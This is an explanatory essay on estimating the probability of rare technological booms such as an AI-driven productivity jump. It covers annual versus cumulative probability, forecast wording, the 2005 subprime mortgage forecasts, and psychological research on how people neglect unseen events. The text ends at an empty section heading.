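# Judging the probability of rare technological booms before they happen

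## What counts as a rare technological boom, and what an annual probability means

A technological boom is a large, lasting jump in productivity (how much an economy produces with a given amount of work and equipment) caused by a new technology. Such jumps are rare enough that an official planning an electricity grid or an investor buying a thirty-year bond may never have lived through one. Both still need to estimate the probability of the next one, because leaving it out of their plans amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

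Holden Karnofsky put numbers on such a transition in *Forecasting transformative AI*, an essay he wrote in 2021 as co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He considered artificial intelligence (AI) that could automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress. He gave it a chance of more than 10 percent of arriving by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. A common first response to such forecasts, and once his own, is that they are too wild. He suggests that this response usually comes from a simple way of looking at the event that makes it seem very unlikely. For example, a founder who expects her company to become the next Google has to consider the enormous number of start-ups that did not. That number gives her a starting probability, which she can then adjust using evidence about her own company. A starting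 probability for a technological boom is harder to find, because it is far from obvious what to count.

### Annual and cumulative probability

A rare event here is one that has a probability of a few percent or less in any one year and large effects if it occurs. Its annual probability is the chance that it occurs in the coming year, given that it has not occurred yet. Its cumulative probability is the chance that it occurs at least once within a stated number of years. Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often the event occurred, per year or per case, in a reference class, the set of past cases they treat as comparable. In Karnofsky's example, the reference class is start-ups.

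A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply. Of all the events to which she gives a 4 percent probability, about 4 in 100 occur. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, so a boom next year would not by itself prove that 4 percent was wrong.

Getting from an annual to a cumulative probability takes one line of algebra. If the annual probability is p, the chance of getting through a year without the event is 1 − p. If p stays the same for n years, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

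cumulative probability = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Annual probability | Over 20 years | Over 40 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 2 percent | 4 percent | 10 percent |
| 1 percent | 18 percent | 33 percent | 63 percent |
| 4 percent | 56 percent | 80 percent | 98 percent |

The bottom row corresponds to an estimate in current research. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), the finance economist Jessica Wachter and the investor Jonathan Wachter treat AI as a series of rare productivity booms and infer from share prices an annual probability of about 4 percent for the years after 2030. In their simulations using that probability, 44 percent of the twenty-year paths contain no further boom, as the formula implies.

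If the probability of a boom is 4 percent a year, someone who predicts every January that none will come that year will be right about 24 times in 25. Over a working life of forty years, the same person has an 80 percent chance of seeing at least one. People who argue about whether to take a boom seriously are sometimes answering different questions, one about the coming year and the other about a whole career.

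People often multiply an annual probability by the number of years, which turns 4 percent a year into 80 percent over twenty years, when the correct figure is 56 percent. They also often read "once in a hundred years" as a timetable, but an annual probability of 1 percent leaves a 37 percent chance that a century passes without the event.

The formula can also be used to work out an annual probability from a cumulative one. If Karnofsky's figures are treated as exact, which he did not intend, 10 percent within fifteen years means about 0.7 percent a year. Reaching 50 percent by 2060 then requires an average of about 2.4 percent a year between 2036 and 2060. After that, the annual probability falls to about 1 percent. His three figures therefore imply an annual probability that rises and then falls, so a single p for the whole century would misrepresent his view. When p changes from year to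 year, the probability of at least one event is 1 minus the product of each year's chance of no event.

Uncertainty about p also matters, because it lowers the long-run chance of a boom. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true annual probability is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 4 percent. Over a century, those rates give cumulative probabilities of about 10 and 98 percent, so she should put the chance of at least one boom at their average, 54 percent. If she averaged the annual rates first, she would get about 2 percent, which the formula turns into 87 percent over a century. Averaging the annual rates first overstates the long-run chance, and in this example the error grows with the horizon, at least up to a century.

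### Capability, productivity and investment

In the autumn of 2026 US growth beat expectations, and Michael Pearce, chief US economist at the consultancy Oxford Economics, attributed this to a "rampant AI boom". He expected growth to depend increasingly on a "capex boom", according to RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026). Capex is capital expenditure, a firm's spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. A surge in capex counts as a technological boom only if productivity jumps as well.

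A jump in what a technology can do does not by itself count as a boom. Karnofsky pointed out in 2021 that well under a century separated the first programmable computers from AI models that could compete with people at recognising speech and images. He also accepted as reasonable the objection that growth in the most developed economies was stagnating over the same period. A new capability raises productivity only once firms have found uses for it and reorganised work around it, which can take decades. Wachter and Wachter cite historical work finding that electrification took roughly 40 years to spread from the power sector to manufacturing and services.

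US output per hour rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It has grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That is a real improvement, but after nearly seven years it has left output per hour less than 5 percent higher than the old rate would have. The faster growth also began well before 2024, when the big technology firms' capital expenditure took off. And output per hour rises whenever firms give each worker more equipment, even if the equipment is no better than before, so part of any gain may come from the spending itself.

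Wachter and Wachter describe the AI boom as "in investment data, but not yet in productivity data". Investment on this scale is evidence of what managers believe, but the two economists acknowledge that the managers may be wrong. They mention the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, where firms built capacity that later demand did not justify. Overbuilding doesn't rule out a productivity boom, however. Americans eventually abandoned about 63 percent of their peak railway mileage, but output per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910.

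Investment is also easy to mistake for productivity because it counts directly towards gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a period. A data centre adds to GDP during construction, whether or not anyone later does anything useful with it. Wachter and Wachter quote an estimate that AI spending accounted for about a fifth of US growth in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that stronger business investment, partly in AI, was among the reasons for a large upward revision of growth in the third quarter of 2026.

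### Writing an event that someone can judge later

"AI will transform the economy" is useless as a forecast, since people who disagree about it now could go on disagreeing in 2046 about whether it had happened. Karnofsky's event is better, but a judge would still have to decide how close to full automation of research is close enough. A forecast that others can score names a quantity, a place, a threshold, a period and the source whose figure decides. The running example from here on is this:

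> In some calendar year from 2027 to 2046, US real GDP grows by at least 10 percent.

Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation. Growth of 10 percent would be far above recent U.S. rates. Real GDP grew 6.2 percent in 2021, during the rebound from the pandemic, and between 2.1 and 2.9 percent in each of the next four years, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' March 2026 edition of *Real Gross Domestic Product*.

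The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product* gives annual U.S. levels back to 1929. Growth calculated from these levels reached 10 percent in five years, two in the 1930s and three during the Second World War. The table shows growth in each of those years and how many percentage points of it came from government purchases, taken from the Bureau's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product*.

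| Year | Growth (percent) | GDP against its highest earlier year | Contribution of government purchases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 10.8 | 18 percent below | 1.9 |
| 1936 | 12.9 | 0.3 percent above | 2.4 |
| 1941 | 17.7 | 18 percent above | 10.3 |
| 1942 | 18.9 | 19 percent above | 28.0 |
| 1943 | 17.0 | 17 percent above | 19.3 |

None of the five is a technological boom. By 1933 the Depression had cut GDP by about a quarter from its 1929 level, and the growth of 1934 and 1936 came from putting idle workers and factories back to use. In 1936 the economy was barely larger than in 1929. Growth in the war years came from mobilisation. In 1942 and 1943 the government's contribution was larger than total growth, so the rest of the economy, taken together, reduced GDP.

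A forecaster who skipped this check would have counted five cases in the 96 years from 1930 to 2025, a base rate of 5.2 percent a year. That rate implies a 66 percent chance of at least one such event over twenty years, although the series contains none in the intended sense. The five years are also not independent evidence, since they belong to one recovery and one war.

So the wording needs two exclusions, stated as rules that don't name particular years. To exclude recoveries, it can measure growth from the highest GDP of any earlier year. That removes 1934 and 1936, and it changes nothing in normal times, when last year's GDP was the highest so far. To exclude mobilisation, it can leave out years in which government purchases supplied more than half of growth. They supplied about 58 percent in 1941, so this rule excludes all three war years, though 1941 only narrowly. Leaving out years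 in which the country is at war would work less well, because the United States entered the war only in December 1941, after most of that year's growth had happened.

Repairs of this kind are risky because anyone who looks at the record first and then removes the inconvenient years can bring any base rate down to zero. Both rules are defensible here because they follow from the question, which concerns technology, and a forecaster could have written them without seeing the data. However, the second rule would also exclude a real technological boom if the state bought most of the output.

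The source needs pinning down as well. The first official estimate of growth in the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4 percent, and the next was 4.3, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Both are annual rates, meaning the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. The actual rise within the quarter was about 1 percent. One spectacular quarter could therefore produce a headline figure above 10 percent in a year that ends far short of it, and a year that first comes in at 9.8 could cross the line on revision. With these points settled, the full wording is:

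> In at least one calendar year from 2027 to 2046, US real GDP is at least 10 percent above its highest level in any earlier year, and government purchases contribute no more than half of that year's growth. The source for both conditions is the Bureau of Economic Analysis's annual figures, as they stand on 31 December of the following year.

At the present scale, a surge of AI investment could not easily meet this test without a gain in productivity. Wachter and Wachter put the five largest spenders' worldwide capital expenditure for 2026 at about 2.4 percent of US GDP. Construction alone would lift growth from its usual 2 or 3 percent to 10 percent only if spending rose by roughly three times that amount in a single year, and by more if some of the equipment were imported.

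The test is more likely to miss a real boom than to count a false one. The near-tripling of output per person in the railway era works out at only about 1.7 percent a year. Japan's tenfold rise between 1945 and 1970, among the fastest on record, averages just under 10 percent, and Japan was rebuilding after a war and adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. A boom as important as the railways could therefore pass without a single year of 10 percent growth. The example tests for an extreme boom, chosen because it would be obvious to everyone, so a "no" at the end of 2047 would not rule out a slower one.

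To estimate the probability of a rare technological boom, a forecaster must find comparable cases, count them, and calculate a rate, even if the count is zero. The forecaster must then check the estimate against investment, share prices, growth models and expert forecasts, and state it in a form that others can check afterwards. Many forecasters never begin this process because they don't consider the boom as a possibility.

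## Why people leave out events they have not seen

Wachter and Wachter end their paper on AI investment with the sentence "Rare events are hard to imagine until they occur." They allow that, if no boom follows, the data centres now under construction will be the largest misallocation of capital in history. But they warn that anyone who is certain of that outcome may be making, in reverse, the mistake of many forecasters in 2007, who left out a collapse in house prices. Someone who is sure that AI will disappoint leaves out the possibility of a jump in productivity.

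The housing case is worth following closely, because the analysts who missed the collapse wrote down their reasons and, in one report, their probabilities.

### What mortgage analysts wrote in 2005

Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with poor credit histories. In the early 2000s banks sold investors securities backed by large pools of these loans, and when US house prices fell after 2006 the losses set off a financial crisis. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2008), a group of Federal Reserve economists, went back to what five large banks and the rating agency Standard & Poor's had written between 2004 and 2006. In *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* they split the growth of foreclosures into two factors:

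growth in foreclosures = sensitivity of foreclosures to house prices × change in house prices

An analyst could misjudge the chance that prices would fall, or how many borrowers would default if they did. In August 2005 analysts at one of the banks published figures for both. According to the online essay *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster*, the bank was Lehman Brothers.

| House prices | Probability (percent) | Loss on the loans (percent) |
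|---|---|---|
| Rise 11 percent a year | 15 | between 1 and 6 |
| Rise 8 percent a year | 15 | between 1 and 6 |
| Slow to a rise of 5 percent a year | 50 | between 1 and 6 |
| Flat for three years, then rise 5 percent a year | 15 | 11.1 |
| Fall 5 percent a year for three years, then rise 5 percent a year ("meltdown") | 5 | 17.1 |

Over the next three years house prices fell slightly faster than in the meltdown scenario. By the autumn of 2008 the prices of securities backed by such loans implied losses of between 17 and 22 percent. The analysts had estimated the damage from a meltdown well, but had given that scenario a probability of 5 percent. They did not discuss what a meltdown would lead to, although their tables implied widespread defaults even among highly rated securities.

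The expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, is between 3 and 7 percent. The meltdown contributes less than one percentage point of that. An investor who prepared for the expected loss would have been ready for less than half of the loss that occurred.

The estimate of the damage is the more surprising achievement, because the analysts had almost no data on how subprime loans performed when house prices fell. In June 2005, one bank declined to project losses for price falls of more than 2.5 percent for this reason. Analysts at another bank compared places where prices had risen a lot with places where they had risen a little. In Bakersfield, California, prices had risen 88 percent since the borrowers took out their loans, and 2 percent of the loans were behind on payments. In Greeley, Colorado, prices had risen only 6 percent, and 20 percent of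 the loans were behind. Gerardi and colleagues extended that bank's estimated relationship between price changes and delinquency to a 20 percent fall in prices and got a delinquency rate of 35 percent, compared with an actual rate of 39 percent.

Not everyone did as well. Standard & Poor's considered a fall of 30 percent for half the loans and 10 percent for the rest, and estimated lifetime losses of 5.8 percent. Analysts at one of the banks estimated more than twice that for the same scenario.

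Most of the analysts were much more relaxed about the chance of a fall in house prices. One bank's analysts called the risk of a national decline remote in December 2005, because annual house price growth had not been negative since at least 1972. Analysts at another bank objected that this was true only before adjusting for inflation. After adjustment, national prices had fallen many times, so whether the record contained a national decline depended on how the analyst defined one.

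The belief persisted after the first evidence against it appeared. Between December 2006 and March 2007, one bank published four house price updates in a row with titles that mentioned stabilisation, but the title of its November 2007 update began with "UGLY!"

The economist Deborah Lucas pointed out in a published comment on the study that none of this proves 5 percent was too low. But 33 years without a national fall is weak evidence that a fall is unlikely. If the annual probability had been 2 percent, and the years independent, the chance of 33 years without a fall would still have been about 51 percent. The Lehman figure of 5 percent over three years is about 1.7 percent a year, which is consistent with that record. The analysts' weaker step was to ignore their estimate after writing it down.

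Forecasting mistakes are easier to discover for house prices than for technology. A monthly index showed the fall in house prices within months, but a jump in productivity may take decades to appear in the statistics, so a forecaster who left out that possibility may not discover the mistake for most of a career.

### Short records mislead even careful observers

Forecasters could leave out events they have not seen even without any psychological bias. An event with an annual probability of 4 percent has about a 50 percent chance of not happening in seventeen years (0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.5). If the annual probability is 1 percent, there is about the same chance of not seeing the event in 69 years.

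Suppose many observers each live through a separate seventeen-year period in which the true probability of an event is 4 percent a year. Each estimates that probability by dividing the number of events they see by the number of years. Half of them see no events and conclude that the probability is zero. About 35 percent see one event and conclude that it is 5.9 percent. The other 15 percent see two or more and arrive at 12 percent or higher. The estimates average 4 percent, so the method is unbiased, but no observer's own estimate is close to 4 percent.

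The situation is worse with technology because everyone who worked in the same country over the same seventeen years saw the same events. If there was no boom, they all estimate its probability as zero, and averaging their estimates doesn't correct the error. A hundred economists who agree that a boom is out of the question may all be relying on the same stretch of history. To do better, they would need evidence from before their own careers or from other countries.

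### How the present situation calls up the past

But few people count years like this. When they judge a risk, what comes to mind depends partly on what is in front of them. Wachter and Kahana (2019) describe this process in *A Retrieved-Context Theory of Financial Decisions*, using a model from research on human memory. Wachter also co-authored the AI paper, and Kahana is a psychologist.

In their model a person observes features of the world, such as a headline or a fall in share prices. She also carries a context, a slowly changing state of mind that the model treats as a set of probabilities for hidden conditions such as "normal times" and "boom". Her memory is a table, M, of which features she has met in which contexts. Three things happen when she observes new features f:

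1. The features call up the contexts in which she met the same features before. The retrieved context, xⁱⁿ, is proportional to M × f, scaled so that its entries add up to one.
2. Her new context is a blend of the old one and the retrieved one: xₜ = (1 − ζ)xₜ₋₁ + ζxⁱⁿ, where ζ is a number between 0 and 1.
3. She stores the new context together with the features: Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + xₜfₜᵀ.

For example, suppose ζ is 0.3 and an engineer thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a boom is under way. She then reads that orders for data centres have doubled. When she saw similar headlines in the past, she put the chance of a boom at 60 percent on average, so her new probability is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 60, or about 19 percent. Her colleague reads the same news and also starts from 2 percent, but he remembers such headlines from the collapse of the telecoms firms, when he put the chance of a boom at 1 percent.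 His new probability is 1.7 percent.

The third step makes the difference last. The engineer stores the headline in memory with a context that has a 19 percent chance of a boom, and will recall that context again on seeing the next similar headline. Recalling an experience adds to memory almost as if the experience had happened again, so an early experience can keep its influence for decades.

Wachter and Kahana cite several findings that fit this explanation. People's stock-market experiences early in life affect whether they later own shares. Analysts' earnings forecasts become more pessimistic on the anniversaries of terrorist attacks. Professional investors took fewer risks just after being reminded of a market decline, and so did students who had watched scenes from a horror film. None of these findings involves a technological boom. They are mostly about money and fear, and several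 measure willingness to take risks, which can change even when a person's estimate of the probability does not.

The theory also explains how people recall an old experience better than it explains what they do without one. If a person has never experienced anything like a boom, her memory holds no boom contexts to retrieve, and the result depends on the associations she started with. Wachter and Kahana do not specify these initial associations and assume only that any feature calls up something.

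Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and two co-authors took up that second problem in *Imagining the Future* (2022). They argue that people imagine a new event by drawing on memories that resemble it, and that different memories compete to come to mind. They tested this with surveys about Covid in 2020, when the disease was new to everyone. People who had been through serious trouble unrelated to Covid tended to be more pessimistic about it. Older people tended to be less pessimistic about how deadly it was, even though they were at greater risk. The economists explain this by the many other memories older people have, which compete with thoughts of the disease. An experiment on the risk of cyberattacks also supported their account.

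For many people, the closest memory of a technological boom is the internet in the 1990s. Remembering it can help them imagine both fast growth and a crash, and which comes to mind first may have little to do with the evidence about AI. Applying the findings to booms is an inference, though, because the surveys and the experiment both dealt with threats.

### Learning from experience and from description

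People can learn about a risk from experience or from a description, and the two can lead to opposite choices. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared them using simple gambles. One group read the amounts and probabilities. The other group learned about them by drawing from each option as often as they liked, at no cost, before making one choice that counted. The typical participant drew about 15 times in total.

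| Risky option | Safe option | Chose risky after reading (percent) | Chose risky after sampling (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48 | 20 |
| 80 percent chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36 | 88 |
| 10 percent chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36 | 72 |
| 80 percent chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | 72 | 44 |

The gamble in the top row, a small chance of a large gain, is the most like a boom. Almost half of the people who read the odds took it, but only a fifth of those who sampled did. In the second row, the rare event is the 20 percent chance of winning nothing, and people who sampled were much less put off by it. In all four rows, people acted as if the rare event was less likely when they had learned about it from experience.

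*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled the later research of this kind, covering more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The gap between the two ways of learning averaged 9.7 percentage points and appeared in 21 of the 33 data sets that allowed the comparison. It was larger for rarer outcomes.

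Most of the gap comes from luck in sampling. Participants typically drew 20 times, or about ten times from each option, and in 36 percent of trials they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. Ten draws will miss an outcome with a probability of 4 percent about two times in three. Wulff and colleagues explain the pattern with the skewness, or lopsidedness, of the number of times an outcome with probability p turns up in N draws:

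skewness = (1 − 2p) / √(Np(1 − p))

For a 4 percent outcome, the skewness is about 1.5 with ten draws and 0.15 with a thousand. When the skewness is large and positive, most people see the rare outcome less often than its true rate and a few see it far more often. The seventeen-year problem therefore also occurs in laboratory experiments with few draws.

Psychologists disagree about whether the gap between choices based on description and choices based on experience persists when people see a representative sample. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, trace the dispute to Fox and Hadar, who argued in 2006 that sampling error was enough to explain the results. Wulff and colleagues found that some gap persisted when they nearly eliminated sampling error. However, Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, in *The reversed description-experience gap*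 (2016), found across two reanalyses and three new experiments that the gap reversed after they controlled for sampling biases. Both sides accept that small samples contribute to the gap, and this is the cause that matters most for booms, because nobody has a large sample of them.

Findings about gambles should be applied to economies with caution. "Rare" in this research means a probability of 20 percent or less, several times higher than the annual probabilities at issue here. *The future of decisions from experience* (Olschewski et al., 2023) notes that the experiments mostly use a simplified task in which people choose repeatedly between two options and see numbers as feedback, whereas the twenty-first century happens only once. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) extends the distinction between description and experience to pandemics,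 climate change and cyberwarfare, but these are dangers, and the extension to windfalls is less well supported.

In the meta-analysis, the gap was about 20 points when one option was safe, but on the same measure it almost disappeared when both were risky. Decisions about a technological boom rarely include a safe option. An official who builds no new power stations avoids the risk of idle capacity but risks a shortage if the boom comes. So the experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

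The experiments suggest why two well-informed people can disagree so widely about the probability of a boom. One may have worked through thirty years of steady 2 percent growth, while the other has spent a year reading about what AI could do. Unlike the readers in the experiments, neither has been told the true probability.

### The forecaster who always says no

Incentives, like short records, encourage forecasters to leave out rare booms. If the chance of a boom is 4 percent a year, a forecaster who says every January that none is coming will be right in about 96 years out of 100, even if she knows nothing about technology. Over ten years in the job, she has about a two-in-three chance of never being wrong.

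Suppose a colleague studies the subject and announces a boom in ten of the 100 years. If four booms occur and he catches two of them, he gives eight false alarms and misses two booms, so he is right in 90 years. An employer who counts correct calls will prefer the woman who always says no, because she is right in 96. Anyone who had to prepare for a boom should prefer the colleague as long as missing one does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm, because he misses two fewer booms than she does and gives eight more false alarms.

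Scoring forecasters by how many calls they get right also encourages them to turn a probability into a yes or a no. A forecaster who puts the chance at 4 percent and one who puts it at 0.01 percent will both say no, and nobody will learn that their estimates differ by a factor of 400.

The banks that wrote the mortgage reports had a different incentive problem. In her comment on Gerardi and colleagues, Lucas argued that banks' research reports are a sales tool. A bank that published a high probability of a housing crash would in effect have advised clients to sell the securities it was marketing. She thought that many investors must have recognised that large losses were possible but had too little reason to avoid them. Löffler (2009) also doubted that the methods were at fault. He suggested that risk managers had failed to use the tools they had, or that bank managers had overruled them.

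If they are right, the housing case is weaker evidence of a failure of imagination than the Wachters' comparison implies. An author may publish a low probability because they couldn't picture the event, or because they had a reason not to publish a higher one. We can't tell from the reports which reason applied, though the bank that listed a meltdown and gave it 5 percent had clearly imagined one.

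Firms that sell chips, AI services or shares in AI companies, by contrast, have a commercial incentive to overstate the probability of a boom, because they gain when people believe one is likely. A reader comparing forecasts should therefore expect salaried economic forecasters to tend to give probabilities that are too low, and companies raising money to tend to give ones that are too high.

### Growth that compounds

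People also underestimate how large a boom could become because of exponential growth bias, the tendency to extend growth in something closer to a straight line than a curve. Wagenaar and Sagaria tested this in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975) by asking people to continue series of numbers that grew by a constant factor. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to answer below a tenth of the correct value.

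In Wachter and Wachter's model, each boom multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. With a 4 percent chance of a boom each year, the sector's expected growth is 0.04 × 1.7, or 6.8 percent a year. Over fifty years, that compounds to a factor of about 27. Someone who ignores compounding and adds 6.8 percent of the starting level each year gets a factor of 4.4. This error makes people underestimate the size of the effect, not its probability, but a person who thinks the effect is small has less reason to ask how probable it is. The opposite mistake is to assume that the growth continues forever, and Wachter and Wachter warn that their figures for such long horizons illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

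### When imagining an event makes it seem more likely

Forecasters who try harder to imagine events that have not yet occurred may also come to think those events are more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to picture Jimmy Carter winning and others to picture Gerald Ford winning. As he reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), people tended to think the outcome they had pictured was more likely, even though they had learned nothing new about either candidate.

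Imagining an event can make it seem more or less likely, depending on how easy it is to imagine. In an experiment published in 1985 as *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Steven Sherman and three co-authors described a fictitious disease to students. Some students read about symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others read about vague ones, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the easy symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, while trying to imagine the vague ones made them think it less likely. A technological boom may therefore seem less likely both because nobody has seen one and because people try to picture it and fail. A well-written scenario makes the boom easier to picture, and so makes it seem more likely.

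People also tend to underestimate causes that are left off a list. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, and asked how often each would be the cause. People who saw the complete diagram attributed 7.8 percent of failures to "all other problems". Others saw a version without three of the main branches, including the starter and the ignition. Everything in those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to 46.8 percent, but it rose only to 14 percent. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake. In the same way, planners who don't list a technological boom as a possibility give it almost no weight.

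Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory on such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description A has a certain support, s(A), meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A against an alternative B is then

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People's estimates for the parts of a category usually add up to more than their estimate for the whole category. Stanford students put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58 percent on average. When the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73 percent.

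The same thing can happen with the running example, a year of 10 percent growth by 2046. A forecaster who gives the event as a whole 3 percent might give 2 percent to AI that automates research, 2 percent to cheap robots and 1 percent to a breakthrough in energy. These add up to 5 percent, although she has no new evidence. The list may have reminded her of real possibilities, or it may only have made her give each one more attention than it deserved. The formula also includes support for the alternative, so she can check her estimate by listing the ways the event might fail to happen in just as much detail, including slow adoption, power shortages, regulation and growth that is rapid but stays below 10 percent. She can then decide whether 5 percent still seems right.

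Another risk of a detailed scenario is that each added detail makes it easier to picture but less probable, because all the details have to come true together. A boom that begins in a particular year, in a particular industry and for a particular reason is always less probable than a boom of any kind.

After a rare event occurs, people often go from ignoring it to expecting it again. Justin Gallagher found in *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) that purchases of US flood insurance jump in the year after a flood and then drift back to their old level. Purchases also rose, by about a third as much, in places that had not flooded but were in the same television market. A flood is some evidence about the risk, and it remains in the record, so the drift back suggests that people forget. Wachter and Kahana mention a similar case from the stock market, which fell another 8 percent on the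 Monday after the crash of Monday 19 October 1987, with no apparent news to explain the second fall.

But a sudden jump in someone's estimate is not necessarily an overreaction. In May 2008, the bank that had kept saying the housing market was stabilising predicted that house prices would fall another 15 percent within a year. Later that year, Gerardi and colleagues described this as a swing to the opposite extreme. In the twelve months after the forecast, the main index of house prices in twenty US cities fell by about 17 percent.

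## What people expected before earlier technological booms

If people leave events they have never seen out of their forecasts, most technological booms should have come as a surprise at the time. Stories of experts who failed to foresee a technology are easy to find, but they cover only one of the four combinations of expectation and outcome, the one where a boom was not expected but happened.

| | A boom came | No boom came, or only a late or small one |
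|---|---|---|
| **People expected it** | Railways, the internet | Very cheap nuclear electricity, fusion power, mass supersonic travel, machines able to do all human work by 1985 |
| **Most experts did not expect it** | The Industrial Revolution, powered flight, the nuclear chain reaction, East Asian growth after 1945 | Countless ideas that nobody remembers |

An invented example shows why all four cells matter. Suppose experts consider 1,000 possible technologies and expect a boom from 50 of them. Ten of those 50 produce one, and so do ten of the other 950. The experts missed half of the booms, and four out of five of the booms they expected never came. Even so, the technologies they expected to boom were 19 times as likely to do so as the others (20 percent against about 1 percent). Knowing only about the ten unexpected booms isn't enough to calculate any of these figures.

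People also choose examples that suit their argument. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, writers who think long-range forecasting is possible list a few old forecasts that look prescient, while those who think it impossible list a few that failed badly. People seldom quote sceptics who turned out to be right, such as those who dismissed perpetual-motion machines, because their stories are dull.

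Hindsight makes past booms look more predictable than they were. Before President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. When the students later tried to recall their answers, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

Some of the best-known quotations about new technology are doubtful. Many people credit Charles Duell, head of the US patent office in 1899, with saying that everything that could be invented already had been. Nobody has found the remark in his writings, and his report for that year described a rising number of patents. Ken Olsen, who founded the computer maker DEC, is famous for doubting that anyone would want a computer at home, but he later said he meant a computer that ran the household.

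### Booms that surprised the experts

Classical economic theory ruled out the Industrial Revolution. Adam Smith argued in 1776 that a country would stop growing once it had acquired all the wealth that its soil, climate and position allowed. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply, which keeps wages low. David Ricardo argued in 1817 that the quality of land limited growth. As farmers moved on to poorer fields, food would cost more, wages would have to rise to pay for it, and profits would fall until nobody had a reason to invest.

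The historian E. A. Wrigley thought this reasoning was correct for the economy the three men knew. Land supplied its food, wool, timber, firewood and fodder for horses. Every industry therefore competed for a fixed amount of land, and growth in one left less land for the others. Coal removed that limit because a mine supplies heat without taking up fields or forests.

Historians often date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1760, so Smith was writing sixteen years into it and Ricardo nearly sixty. They failed to recognise a boom that had already begun, but it was hard to see because growth was slow. On the figures that Wachter and Wachter use, British output per person grew by about 0.7 percent a year between 1760 and 1840. Some people did expect great progress, including William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet, whom Malthus wrote his essay to refute. However, they expected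 it to come from the advance of reason and knowledge rather than from coal.

Wilbur Wright, one of the inventors of the aeroplane, told an audience in Paris in 1908 that he had said to his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. Their 1901 glider had produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They flew a powered machine in December 1903. H. G. Wells believed that flight was coming but was also far too cautious about the date. In *Anticipations* (1901), he thought a successful aeroplane very probable before 1950.

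In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that it was fanciful to expect useful power from transforming atoms. Newspapers differed on his exact words, but he had good reason for doubt. Physicists could split a nucleus by firing particles at it, and a hit might release more energy than the particle carried, but so few particles hit a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it released. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech and soon thought of a way round the problem. If some element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the reaction would keep itself going. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago, which included Szilard, achieved a chain reaction in December 1942.

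Some experts in the 1960s expected a boom in Africa, but it came in East Asia. The economists William Easterly and Ross Levine noted in a 1997 paper that a leading textbook of the 1960s had ranked Africa's growth potential above East Asia's, and that the World Bank's chief economist had picked out seven African countries as capable of growing by 7 percent a year. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal's *Asian Drama* (1968) is weaker evidence of what people expected, though writers often name him as the man who missed East Asia's rise. The book was gloomy about weak governments, rigid institutions and growing populations, but it dealt mainly with the countries between Pakistan and the Philippines and left out Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Over the quarter-century to 1990, output per person hardly grew in Africa, while in East Asia and the Pacific it rose by more than 5 percent a year.

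Flight and the chain reaction were new capabilities, and neither raised a whole country's productivity at once. They are still useful evidence about expectations because the doubters gave their reasons. Rutherford was right about bombardment, Ricardo was right about an economy that ran on land, and the Wrights were right that their glider lacked lift. Each had a sound argument against the known method and treated it as an argument against every method. People in the fault-tree experiment made a similar mistake when they gave too little weight to causes missing from the diagram.

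### Booms that came late, small or not at all

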